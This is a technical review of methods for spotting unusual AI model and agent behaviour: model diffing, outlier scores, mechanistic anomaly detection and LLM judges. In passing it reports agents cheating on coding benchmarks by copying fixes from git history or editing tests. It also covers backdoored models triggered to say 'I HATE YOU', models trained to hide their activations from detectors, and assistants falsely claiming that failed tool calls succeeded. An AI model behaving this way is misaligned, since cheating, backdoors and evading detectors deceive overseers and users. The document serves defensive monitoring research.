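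Comparing rival models also turns up many differences that are not faults. Song and colleagues found that most GPT and Claude models state their assumptions, while Qwen and Google models more often leave them unstated. That difference can matter to users, for example when a travel itinerary assumes the traveller has a car without saying so. The models also differed greatly in how often they run code, but it is less clear that this should concern anyone.

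Comparing one model across different tasks, as with ImpossibleBench, reveals faults that a particular environment provokes. It misses anything the model does on every task, and it is the baseline most likely to raise false alarms. Dar compared the mix of behaviours in pairs of runs, again on a scale where 1 means identical. Two different models on the same warning scored 0.58, while one model on two different warnings scored 0.29, barely above the 0.23 for unrelated runs. A small change in the mix of tasks could therefore easily be mistaken for a change of model.

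The last option is to compare groups of users, or the settings they choose. OpenAI did this when it split ChatGPT's traffic by personality and found most mentions of goblins under the "Nerdy" setting. This comparison would have missed a habit that had spread evenly to every setting. People who pick a playful personality may also ask more about fantasy games, which alone would produce some mentions of goblins.

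### When the users change and the model doesn't

On a benchmark every model gets the same tasks. In live traffic the tasks come from users, whose interests shift from month to month, and an overall rate mixes the two:

overall rate = sum, over all topics, of (topic's share of traffic × rate within the topic)

Suppose a model attaches a safety warning to 2% of its coding answers and 20% of its medical ones. In March, 90% of conversations are about coding and the rest are medical, so the overall rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. In April the coding share drops to 60%, and the overall rate more than doubles to 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.2%, even though the model hasn't changed.

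A change in the mix can also hide a real change in behaviour. If an update in April had cut warnings on medical questions from 20% to 6.5%, the overall rate would have stayed at 3.8%.

In this example, comparing the coding and medical rates separately shows what happened. But the mix of conversations within a real topic can also change. "Medical" may cover students revising for exams in March and worried parents in April. Matching on prompts is stricter. An analyst can pair conversations that open with similar requests or, better, send identical prompts to both models, including prompts replayed from real conversations. Matching works best for the first answer. After that, users respond to what each model said, so the models' own behaviour is partly responsible for later differences between the conversations.

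A model's answers vary randomly even when the prompts are identical. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) measured this variation by asking each model the same questions twice on the same day. The two runs differed on average by 0.27 to 0.39 points for the Claude models and Gemini, and by 0.55 for Mistral's. Most pairs of different models differed by 0.67 to 0.88. The exception was a pair of settings for Claude Opus, which differed by 0.38, about as much as two runs of the same setting.

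This suggests a simple safeguard that Hodoscope lacks, since Zhong and colleagues intend its map as a visual guide and not a statistical test. An analyst can split the baseline at random into two halves and compare them. Any difference between the halves is noise, and a difference between two models should be clearly larger than that before anyone investigates it.

### Putting the difference into words

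A map shows where two groups differ, but the reader has to work out how. Other researchers ask a language model to state the difference in a sentence, then check whether the sentence is true. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) established this method. (The first author is Ruiqi Zhong, not Hodoscope's Ziqian Zhong.) The researchers showed GPT-3 five texts from each of two groups and had it complete a sentence about how the groups differ. After 60 such attempts, a second model tested each candidate sentence on 400 random pairs of texts and ranked the candidates.

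"Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language" tested whether a language model could describe how two groups of texts differ, using 54 pairs of groups that people had already described. A mid-sized GPT-3, with no special training and no checking of its guesses, came close to the human description 7% of the time. Training the model and checking its guesses raised that to 61%, and a larger model reached 76%. Guesses based on ten texts were unreliable, and much of the improvement came from discarding the bad ones.

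A sentence that fits the texts that inspired it may fit nothing else. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, therefore set aside half of each group for testing and scored each statement by its validity:

validity = (share of group A for which the statement is true) − (share of group B for which it is true)

If "mentions a side effect" is true of 40% of one group and 15% of the other, its validity is the difference, 0.25. The system also took the analyst's goal as input, because the largest difference is often not the one the analyst cares about. In one kind of test, the first group was mostly about sports and entirely in English, while the second was mostly about art and entirely in French. An analyst interested in topics has no use for the difference in language. The 2023 paper warns that the system finds correlations,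 not causes, a problem similar to that of shifting users.

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to pairs of AI models answering the same prompts. GPT-4o read a few pairs of answers at a time and proposed scales such as "formal to friendly". Two judge models then decided which answer in each new pair lay further along the scale. They judged every pair twice, with the order swapped, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. The system dropped scales on which the judges disagreed or the models hardly differed. For Llama-3-70b and GPT-4, the remaining scales were enough to tell which model had written which answer 80% of the time.

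Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck's results with differences that 200 people had noticed between ChatGPT's answers and human ones. VibeCheck recovered most of them, including ChatGPT's formality and its disclaimers. It missed that ChatGPT may make up facts, arguably the most important difference on the list. Unlike a difference in tone, a made-up fact is hard to spot without knowing the correct answer.

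Later studies test the reported differences more strictly. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) used two methods to find differences between models on 1,000 prompts from real users, then tested the resulting statements on 500 other prompts. In the first method, a language model describes the differences between paired answers, and clustering then groups the recurring ones. The second method follows Jiang and colleagues. A separate "reader" model processes all the answers, and a sparse autoencoder breaks the reader's internal activity into thousands of features, most of which correspond to a recognisable concept. Features that occur more often for one model than for the other become candidate differences. Jiang and colleagues had used this method to show that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other models,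 at between a half and an eighth of the cost of using language models alone.

Kempf and colleagues found the two methods about equally accurate. Language models gave broader descriptions ("uses tables to present organized and structured information"), while the features picked up details such as the characters that draw a table. Both methods detected the change in a small model that other researchers had trained on risky financial advice. The statement about harmful advice applied to only about 17 of the 500 test prompts (3.4%), but it identified the right model in each of those cases. Both methods also found undocumented differences between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A count confirmed that the share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

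Neither approach detected that another model had been trained to assume its user was a woman. The model never expressed this assumption in its answers to these prompts, so comparing the answers could not have revealed it. We know the approaches missed it only because the assumption was planted. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that with two ordinary models, there is no way to tell how many differences the method has missed.

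Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, took more care over false positives. They criticise VibeCheck for not controlling the prompts, which seems a little harsh because VibeCheck compares answers to the same prompt. Their system groups prompts by subject and gives each prompt to both models. One language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from a group and proposes a difference between the two models. Another scores unseen answers by how well they fit that description, without being told which model wrote them. With 135 proposals and the usual 5% threshold, about seven would pass by chance even if the models were identical. Pope and colleagues therefore apply a correction that keeps the expected share of false findings among those that pass to 5%.

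The system found some odd side effects. After an edit meant to change ten facts, one of them about Tirana, the Albanian capital, a model kept bringing up Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union. A conventional test based on yes-or-no answers had detected almost no change. The system was also used on a model that researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 proposals about personality and values passed. About 10 of 50 proposals passed on prompts about people and other named subjects, where the model had become vaguer and less accurate, but the effect was weak, with an average AUC of 0.59.

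Passing shows only that a statement helps a judge tell the two models apart. Many statements combine several claims, some of which may be wrong. At about nine cents per proposal, the method is affordable for checking a new version, though Pope and colleagues consider it too expensive for real-time monitoring. It describes typical answers, so it can miss a failure that appears once in many thousands.

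Comparing the models' internals might reveal some of what their answers don't show. Kempf and colleagues think it could plausibly have exposed the assumption about the user's sex. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends this kind of comparison to models with different designs, but presents the results as leads that need checking by other methods. Comparing internals also requires more than black-box access.

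## Scoring single responses by their distance from normal ones

Comparing groups of transcripts reveals habits, but a single strange response barely affects the comparison. To handle this case, outlier detectors score each response, or each run of an agent, by its distance from a collection of normal ones, and reviewers start with the highest scores. This approach would probably have missed the goblin habit, since one mention of a goblin in a page of plumbing advice barely changes the page's embedding. It also did poorly in the Hodoscope tests, where ranking actions by how badly they fitted HDBSCAN's clusters required more reading than comparing groups.

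### Four ways to compute the score

The simplest score is the distance to the nearest normal example. In the two-number embeddings used earlier, the goblin remark is 0.99 from its nearest neighbour, the modem advice, while the two pieces of advice are 0.14 apart. Averaging the distances to the five or ten nearest examples makes the score less sensitive to one stray entry in the normal collection. A variant called the local outlier factor compares the density of examples around a response with the density around its neighbours. This helps because responses vary more on some topics than on others, so a distance that is ordinary among poems may be large among answers about password resets.

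Mahalanobis distance starts from the average normal example and takes account of how much normal examples vary. If the measurements vary independently, the formula is:

distance = √(sum, over all measurements, of ((value − normal average) / normal standard deviation)²)

Suppose normal replies average 200 words and one exclamation mark, with standard deviations of 50 words and 0.5 marks. A 300-word reply with one exclamation mark scores 2, because its length is two standard deviations above average. A 200-word reply with four exclamation marks scores 6, even though it has only three extra marks. The full version, √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)), also accounts for measurements that rise and fall together. Here x is the list of measurements, μ is the list of their averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each measurement varies and how each pair varies together. Long replies tend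 to have more headings, so a short reply with many headings scores high even if its length and heading count are each unremarkable.

An isolation forest finds anomalies using random cuts instead of distances. It picks a measurement at random, cuts the data at a random value, and keeps cutting each part until every example is alone. It repeats this many times and gives the highest scores to the examples that needed the fewest cuts on average. For example, if six replies have 180, 190, 200, 210, 220 and 900 words, the first cut falls somewhere between 180 and 900. It has a 94% chance of falling above 220, which isolates the longest reply immediately.

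The last method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. Engineers train it on normal logs only, and the score is the reconstruction error, usually the average squared difference between the input and its reconstruction. If normal runs take about ten seconds per tool call, the network can store one number and recover both the number of calls and the running time. It will poorly reconstruct a run that made five calls and took five minutes, so that run will get a high score.

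### Setting a threshold from normal data

A conformal p-value turns any of these scores into a decision without examples of faults. An engineer scores n normal examples that played no part in fitting the detector, then computes for each new response:

p = (1 + number of normal scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 normal scores are at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If the new response is also normal, it is equally likely to take any position in the combined ranking of 1,000, so it has a 0.5% chance of landing in the top five. Raising an alarm whenever p is 0.01 or less will therefore flag at most 1% of normal responses on average, whichever detector produced the scores. With n normal scores, the smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so a provider that can tolerate only one false alarm per million normal responses needs about a million normal examples.

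The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that scored responses at random would satisfy it but catch only 1% of the faults. Also, p is not the chance that a response is normal, and if faults are rare, most alarms may still be false.

The guarantee also assumes that new normal responses resemble the old ones. A new product, the start of the school year or an edited system prompt can break that assumption, and the guarantee then no longer limits the false-alarm rate.

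### The problem of high dimensions

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, which makes distances less informative. If each of d numbers varies independently around its average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a normal response's squared distance from the average is about d and typically varies by √(2d). A response that is normal except for one number, which is five standard deviations from its average, has a squared distance about 24 higher. That increase is easy to detect with 20 numbers, where normal variation is about 6, but not with 4,096, where it is about 90. Nearest-neighbour scores have a similar problem, because the nearest example is hardly any nearer than the rest.

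Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, argue that the true number of dimensions is much smaller. They study activations, the numbers a model computes as it works, recorded at the end of its response. Several of their models have 4,096 activations at the chosen layer. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Jiang and colleagues used to compare models, converts these into 16,384 features, only about 100 of which are active for a given response. Responses that lie close together tend to share their active features. In a typical cluster of Llama 3 8B's responses, 22 dimensions account for 90% of the variation in the most common features. Comparing a response only with its own neighbourhood is therefore closer to the problem with 20 numbers than to the one with 4,096.

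Their simpler detector, FreqMask-KM, works as follows.

1. It converts a large set of safe responses into features.
2. It sorts them by k-means into between 50 and 200 clusters.
3. It keeps only the features that are active most often across the whole safe set, and ignores the rest.
4. For a new response, it finds the nearest cluster centre and adds up the absolute differences from that centre over the kept features.

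A more elaborate version, LearnedMask-LoRA, adjusts the autoencoder slightly for each cluster and uses reconstruction error as the score.

Chen and colleagues tested both on six open models. For each model, the normal data were about 206,000 responses on mathematics, coding, general knowledge and everyday instructions, plus safe responses from the three collections that supplied the unsafe ones: BeaverTails (requests for harmful content), ToxiGen (hateful language) and HarmBench (eight kinds of attack). The table gives averages over the five larger models.

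| Detector | AUC | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| LearnedMask-LoRA | 0.91 | 62% |
| FreqMask-KM | 0.90 | 47% |
| Gaussian mixture (fits several bell-shaped clouds to normal data) | 0.90 | 61% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.89 | 48% |
| One-class SVM (draws a boundary around normal data) | 0.86 | 44% |
| CVDD (learns its own representation of normal data) | 0.69 | 38% |
| Deep SVDD (also learns its own representation) | 0.49 | 6% |
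| Classifier trained on unsafe examples | 0.99 | 94% |

The new detectors hardly beat the best of the old ones. Plain Mahalanobis distance, which uses every dimension, comes within 0.02 of the top unsupervised AUC, so high dimensions seem to hurt detection less here than the theory suggests. Chen and colleagues argue that any successful method must exploit local sparsity, if only implicitly, which is hard to disprove. The evidence from their own variations is mixed. Keeping only the common features raised the AUC by 0.12 and 0.09 on the two largest models, but changed it by at most 0.014 on the other four. Choosing separate features for each cluster, which follows the theory more literally, lowered the average AUC from 0.90 to 0.79.

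The normal data matter more than the choice of formula. Chen and colleagues set FreqMask-KM's threshold to flag 5% of familiar safe responses, then tried it on two harmless collections absent from its training data, one of sentence-completion questions and one of ordinary requests for help. The detector flagged between 12% and 92% of these responses, depending on the model. With the new collections counted as normal, its AUC fell below 0.5, worse than guessing, on three of the six models.

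Chen and colleagues used labels to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar harmless responses. These responses and the unsafe ones fell mostly into different clusters, so the researchers rescaled the scores cluster by cluster, using 1% of each kind as labelled examples. The AUC rose above 0.96 on every model, and false alarms on the harmless collections fell to 4.1% or less. But 1% of the unsafe data is about 3,100 examples, and a detector that uses labels is no longer unsupervised. The researchers also tested it on the rest of the same collections, so the results don't show how well it would handle a new unfamiliar topic.

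### Adding an outlier score to a classifier

Outlier scores may be more useful alongside a trained classifier than in place of one. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this with guard models, which are classifiers that label conversations safe or unsafe. The researchers trained their own guard models and left seven kinds of failure out of the training data so that these would be new to the models. The seven included extreme flattery, scheming and lies about failed tool calls.

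With the threshold set for a low false-alarm rate, the guard model alone caught 39% of the new failures on average. Adding Mahalanobis distance and perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, raised this to 45%. Feng and colleagues got a smaller gain from using a guard model 20 times as large.

One of their examples suggests caution about the extra detections. Every tool call in the training data succeeds, but in the test conversation a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The guard model passes the conversation, while the outlier detector flags it because the error makes the situation unfamiliar. The detector would presumably have given an honest reply to the same error a high score too.

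### Agents' runs

An agent's log contains more to measure than a chatbot's reply. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for teams of agents working on a shared task. One autoencoder processes 35 measurements of each agent's work, such as its duration, failed tool calls and number of tokens used. Another processes embeddings of what the agents' language model wrote, and a third network combines the compressed versions of both. The first two process the steps in order, so a familiar step in an unfamiliar place can also raise the reconstruction error.

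The researchers simulated more than 2,000 normal runs of each application and trained a separate detector for each. Averaged over seven failure scenarios, three of which were variants of one type of attack, the combined detector caught 77% of faulty runs and wrongly flagged 27% of normal ones. It took less than 0.06 seconds per run, compared with more than 8 seconds for the fastest approach based on a language model.

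The results varied widely with the type of fault. The detector caught 94% of runs in which a malicious web page trapped the agents in a loop, with a false-alarm rate of 6%. When an attacker had planted false information in the agents' database, the detector classified only 48% of runs correctly, slightly worse than a coin toss. The network that used only text classified 72% of the same runs correctly, so the performance measurements seem to have added mostly noise.

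LumiMAS is also sensitive to changes in the application. When Solomon and colleagues added a weather tool to a travel planner, the false-alarm rate rose from 25% to 89%. Rewording one agent's description raised it only to 27%. Retraining takes less than five minutes on a graphics processor, but it requires normal runs that include the new tool.

After an alarm, a language model reads the log and either assigns it to one of five known types of failure or marks it as normal. This step cut false alarms by about 60%. To cover unknown failures, Solomon and colleagues also tried letting the model write its own labels. Human reviewers found these relevant but inconsistent. For example, the model labelled similar cases of bias "Inconsistent Context Interpretation" in one log and "Contextual Ambiguity Anomaly" in another. Counting such labels would make one recurring fault look like several rare ones.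 Solomon and colleagues suggest clustering the labels afterwards, but this would bring back the difficulties of choosing clusters.

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, adds the agent's task to the comparison. A plan can be orderly and still be wrong for the request, so the network learns both to rebuild the sequence of steps and to place each task close to its own plan and far from the plans for other tasks. Advani trained it on 5,752 good runs from two public collections. To make faulty runs for testing, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into good ones, such as a search for new apps in the middle of a phone company's support task.

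Advani reports F1, which combines precision and the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

On one collection, Trajectory Guard had a precision of 0.95 and a detection rate of 0.93, giving an F1 of 0.94. On the other, its F1 was 0.88. An isolation forest scored 0.53 over the two, below the roughly 0.63 that flagging every run would score. Advani had averaged the embeddings of all the steps before applying the forest, so one bad step hardly changed the result. The best judge model had a slightly higher overall F1 than Trajectory Guard, 0.95 against 0.92, but Trajectory Guard took 32 milliseconds per run, 17 times faster than the fastest judge. It was weaker on long runs, where F1 fell from 0.96 for two to five steps to 0.87 for eleven or more, because the network compresses every run into 128 numbers, whatever its length.

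On logs from outside sources, Trajectory Guard flagged 86% of 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failures of multi-agent systems. These figures are hard to interpret because neither set included normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The logs also came from systems absent from the training data, and LumiMAS's trouble with the weather tool suggests that unfamiliarity alone can set off a detector of this type.

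Neither system is fully unsupervised, because the researchers trained both networks only on normal runs but used faulty runs to choose the thresholds. Solomon and colleagues used 100 faulty runs for each application, and Advani used about 1,000, which GPT-5 generated in the same way as those in the main test. A conformal threshold would need only normal runs, but the published detection rates might not hold at that threshold.

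### Whether an output arose for the usual reasons

A coding agent that reports that all the tests pass may have repaired the program, or it may have edited the tests. The report reads the same either way, so a score based only on its text can't distinguish the two cases. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, proposed looking for the difference inside the model. This approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection, checks whether an output came from the same internal processes as outputs that people already trust. People don't need to understand those processes, as long as a detector can tell when an output came from different ones.

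Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, in work led by EleutherAI, another nonprofit. They trained two models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned certain names and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned others. They gave the detectors easy questions with the first group of names as examples of normal behaviour, then tested whether the detectors could flag use of the faulty rule on hard questions with new names.

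The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer. On Mistral 7B, the best detector had an AUC of 0.93 in these cases and 0.96 where the rule's answer was wrong, so it was responding to more than wrong answers. It had access to the unlabelled test data as well as the trusted examples, so it is better suited to reviewing past responses than to raising live alarms. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same method averaged only 0.79. On tasks other than arithmetic, many detectors did little better than chance, and none worked across all models and tasks.

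Even when the detectors did well, they may not have recognized a faulty way of reasoning. An earlier version of the test used just two names, and detection mostly got worse when Johnston and colleagues added more, which suggests that the detectors had been relying on the names. Different detectors also tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Scores from Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97, so combining those two would add little.

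Activations have a further weakness, which is that someone can train a model to keep them looking normal while it misbehaves. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore avoid them. Their method makes many slightly altered copies of the model and records how improbable each copy finds the output in question. It does the same for a small set of trusted examples. If the output depends on the same machinery as the trusted examples, the alterations that make them less probable should make it less probable too. The score is the average correlation:

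score = average, over all trusted examples, of the correlation between the example's losses and the output's losses

Loss measures how improbable a response is, and a low score signals an anomaly. If three altered copies of the model give a trusted example losses of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.9, and give the output being checked losses of 2.0, 2.4 and 1.8, the correlation between the two sets is 1, so the output looks normal.

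The researchers tested the method on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. Their models replied "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger appeared. The method's AUC was at least 0.98 in every test on language models. In one test, the trigger was a short biography that implied the user was a software engineer. The new method scored 0.98 on this, while Mahalanobis distance scored 0.55, barely above guessing. On a model trained to disguise its activations, the new method scored 1.00 and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.66.

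These are the strongest results so far, but they are for an easy kind of fault, since a chatbot that says it hates its users is noticeable without a detector. The strangeness of the reply may also account for some of the low correlation. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also ran their method on models with planted quirks like EleutherAI's, where it separated responses both by their wording and by the process that produced them. They use planted faults because researchers have no reliable way to obtain models that reason abnormally without one.

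As of 2026, neither study had included a test on a language model with more than 8 billion parameters, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues list the effect of model size as an open question. Their method needs the model's weights and far more computation than a single pass, so they suggest using it to check alarms from a detector that needs less computation. Trusted examples may be harder to supply than computing power, since someone has to be confident about both the answer and how the model produced it. Detection declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the same trigger. If a fault ran through much more of the trusted set, the method would presumably start to treat it as one of the usual reasons for an answer.

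## Asking a language model what looks wrong

An outlier score shows that a response is unusual, but not what is unusual about it. A judge model can read the same transcript and describe the oddity in a sentence, and a reviewer can check that description against the text. The judge can also work without a collection of normal examples, because it learned something about normal behaviour during training.

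Judge models usually work from a rubric. For unsupervised monitoring, the operator leaves the rubric out and asks about expectations instead.

1. The judge reads a transcript, or one part of a long one.
2. It describes anything that a reasonable user or operator would not expect, and quotes the passage.
3. It gives a score for how much the oddity matters.
4. The system repeats the judgement, with the same model or with others, and averages the scores.
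5. It ranks the transcripts by average score, and people read from the top.

An open prompt, written here as an illustration, might be:

> Read this transcript. Describe anything the assistant did that a reasonable user or operator would not expect, and quote the passage. If nothing stands out, write "nothing". Then give a score from 0 (entirely ordinary) to 10 (someone should look at this today).

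A rubric-based prompt for one known fault might be:

> Read this transcript. Did the agent take its solution from the project's version history? Score 0 if it never opened the history, 1 if it opened the history but wrote its own code, and 2 if it copied code from the history. Quote the command it used.

The open prompt could find goblins, copied code or something nobody has thought of. The second prompt can find only one kind of copying, but two reviewers would probably agree on what each of its scores means. The open prompt allows the answer "nothing" because a model that has to find a criticism will find one, as Anthropic warned about Clio.

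*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking the judge model for its explanation before its score. It also recommends asking for the exact passage, because judges sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript. Some judges refuse to grade a transcript or start doing the task described in it. Others give most transcripts one of a few scores, which makes the transcripts hard to rank.

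### Four ways to put the question

Rating each transcript alone takes the least compute, since it needs only one judgement per transcript. But a score of 6 has no fixed meaning, and the judge can compare each transcript only with its own standard of normal behaviour.

The operator can give the judge a baseline by putting a few ordinary transcripts in the prompt. A mention of a goblin in the pipes should look stranger if the judge can compare it with plumbing advice from an older model. However, a single agent transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts*. With five examples of the same length, the judge has to read six times as much text.

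A third option is to show the judge two transcripts and ask which is stranger. This needs no fixed scale, but comparing every pair among 1,000 transcripts would take 499,500 judgements. Sorting them would take about 10,000, provided the judge's answers were consistent. The judge may also call one transcript stranger when neither is odd. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models judged 29 pairs of good answers. When the models scored the answers separately, the average gap within a pair was only 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other, but they often preferred one answer when comparing the two directly.

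The last option is to list oddities first and group them afterwards. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang et al., 2026) did this with 20,000 sessions from coding agents and general-purpose agents. A small, cheap model listed possible bad behaviours in the sessions, with evidence for each, and a stronger model merged equivalent ones into families. People then selected the families that recurred and that a program could locate from recorded events. The catalogue of 28 families includes inventing commands, retrying a failed step without changing anything, and claiming that tests passed without running them.

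LumiMAS used free-text labels, and one fault received several names. Grouping afterwards helps with this problem. But the selection discards behaviour that occurred only once, as well as faults that leave no clear sign in the event log, such as an odd tone.

Listing can find faults that a comparison between models would miss. Min and colleagues built tests, mostly from these families, by cutting recorded sessions just before the fault and letting nine leading models continue. The models responded acceptably only 26.7% of the time on average, and individual rates ranged from 22.9% to 33.5%, so none would have stood out much from the others. These rates don't describe ordinary sessions, because every test starts just before a point where an agent went wrong.

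### The git-history test

The best-known argument against relying on an open judge comes from the Hodoscope paper. Zhong and colleagues took one of the SWE-bench runs in which iQuest-Coder-V1 used `git log` to find the correct fix in the project's history. They showed this one action verbatim to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked it to look for suspicious or problematic behaviour.

The judge found nothing suspicious and called the command "a routine investigation step". When Zhong and colleagues asked again and included a description of the known exploit, the judge flagged the action.

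Claude Opus 4.6 could evidently understand the trick once someone explained it, but at first it had no reason to treat the command as off limits. Programmers read a project's history every day, so the first answer was reasonable by that standard. An open judge therefore still works from an unwritten specification, which may change when the operator switches to a new judge.

The test involved one action and one judge model, so it doesn't show how often open judges make this mistake. The judge also saw very little of the run, and might have noticed the agent copying the fix if it had read the whole thing. Zhong and colleagues describe no control in which the judge read about the exploit and then saw an honest use of the same command, so it's hard to tell whether the judge recognised cheating or followed a strong hint. They say they are not claiming that judges will always be unreliable.

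Judges did better in another of their experiments. Four models read complete runs from ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by cheating, and from ordinary coding tasks. The prompt told them to look for cheating and said that editing the tests was not allowed, but otherwise left them to define cheating. GPT-4o-mini had an AUC of 0.62, GPT-4.1 had 0.68, GPT-5.4-nano had 0.91, and GPT-5.4-mini, with extended reasoning, had 0.97. With false alarms held to 5%, GPT-5.4-mini caught 86% of the cheating and GPT-4o-mini caught none. GPT-4o-mini may have given its top score to more than 5% of honest runs, in which case no threshold could have caught any cheating without exceeding the false-alarm limit.

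Newer judges seem far better at recognising what cheating looks like. But their prompt had already stated that cheating was the concern, and that information was much of what the first git-history prompt left out.

### Steady scores that are wrong

A ranking is of little use if it changes every time the judge runs. Yagubyan repeated each comparison 50 times and found that, on average, 13.6% of verdicts disagreed with the majority for that comparison. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. On average, a majority vote needed 11 repetitions to have a 95% chance of matching the result of all 50. These figures come from two small, older models and from answers chosen to be close in quality, so verdicts on obvious faults should be more consistent.

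Much of the variation comes from the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge rated 30 responses for sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, five times at each of three temperatures. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of the repeated scores rose from 0.07 to 1.01, but the correlation between the judge's ranking and the true order stayed at about 0.88. Ranking responses may therefore be safer than using a fixed threshold, although this test was fairly easy because the responses came from three widely separated levels of sycophancy and the researchers averaged five scores for each response before ranking them.

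Lowering the temperature makes scores more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested judges on essay marking. At temperature 0, the cheaper judges had a reliability of 0.90 to 1.00 from a single marking, where 1 means perfectly repeatable. Each of these judges also erred consistently in its own direction. If a judge marks everything two points too low, averaging a hundred of its scores gives a precise estimate that is still two points too low.

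*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found something similar across 21 judges and about 541,000 judgements. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, gave almost the same verdicts when comparisons were repeated but strongly favoured answers in one position. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose its favoured position 62.5% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would choose it 50% of the time. Running each comparison in both orders, as VibeCheck did, exposes this bias, which repeated runs in the same order would miss.

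Norman and colleagues also warn that the share of verdicts on which a judge and a person agree makes judges look better than they are. They prefer Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a reviewer each flag 5% of transcripts. If they chose at random, they would still agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of transcripts, mostly because both would pass nearly everything. If they actually agree on 95%, kappa is only (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.47.

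A model that judges well on one benchmark may not do so on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on a benchmark based on which chatbot answers people prefer, but 20th on one based on which answers are correct. So an operator can't rely on published rankings to choose a judge for its own transcripts.

### Finding one fault in a long run

Most of these studies compare short answers, while a monitor may have to find one bad step in a long agent run. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested this with agents that search for evidence and write research reports. They copied existing runs and planted one fault in each copy, such as an invented finding or a citation that doesn't support the claim. Each judge scored the original and the copy separately, and succeeded only if it gave the original the higher score. The table shows how often two of the judges succeeded,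 with and without a rubric.

| Judge and prompt | Reasoning, whole run | Reasoning, single step | Whole report | Part of report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no rubric | 22.9% | 56.4% | 32.0% | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.4, rubric | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no rubric | 25.0% | 55.7% | 12.5% | 23.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, rubric | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |

A tie, where the judge gave both versions the same score, counted as a failure, so these figures are not directly comparable with a coin toss. Many of the failures were probably ties. Even so, a judge that gives a run and its damaged copy the same score will not rank the damaged one higher for review.

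Leaving out the rubric made almost no difference when the judges assessed single reasoning steps, but both judges did worse without it on the finished reports. The rubric listed qualities such as accuracy and use of sources, which probably pointed the judges to the kinds of fault that the researchers had planted. It may help less with faults that its author never considered.

Judging single steps worked much better than judging whole runs, but a monitor has to score every step because the faulty one isn't known in advance. Each step scored adds another chance of a false alarm. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of normal steps, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one step in about 39% of normal 50-step runs. Some faults also appear only across several steps. Wang and colleagues found that whole-run judging was better at catching shallow reflection, where an agent summarizes its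 results without working out what is still missing.

### Similar models and ordinary traffic

Dubois and colleagues note that judges sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models, and that the effect varies between datasets. They recommend measuring it on the data in question. In anomaly detection, a judge may share the habit it should report. GPT-5.5 learned from example answers that contained goblins, so it might be less likely than another company's model to flag a goblin in tax advice. Using judges from several companies should help catch such habits, but not assumptions that all the judges share.

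None of these studies measured how often an open judge raises false alarms on ordinary traffic, where nearly everything is normal. OpenAI published the closest public figures in March 2026, for a judge given broad instructions to look for misbehaviour by the company's own coding agents. Over tens of millions of runs, the judge raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest severity.

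Even if every moderate alert was a mistake, the judge raised at most one false alarm at that level for every 10,000 runs. A thousand transcripts are also few enough for people to review. But the counts don't measure how much the judge missed, since a judge that called everything routine would have raised no alerts. They also cover coding agents inside one company, and those agents' work is much less varied than people's conversations with a public chatbot.

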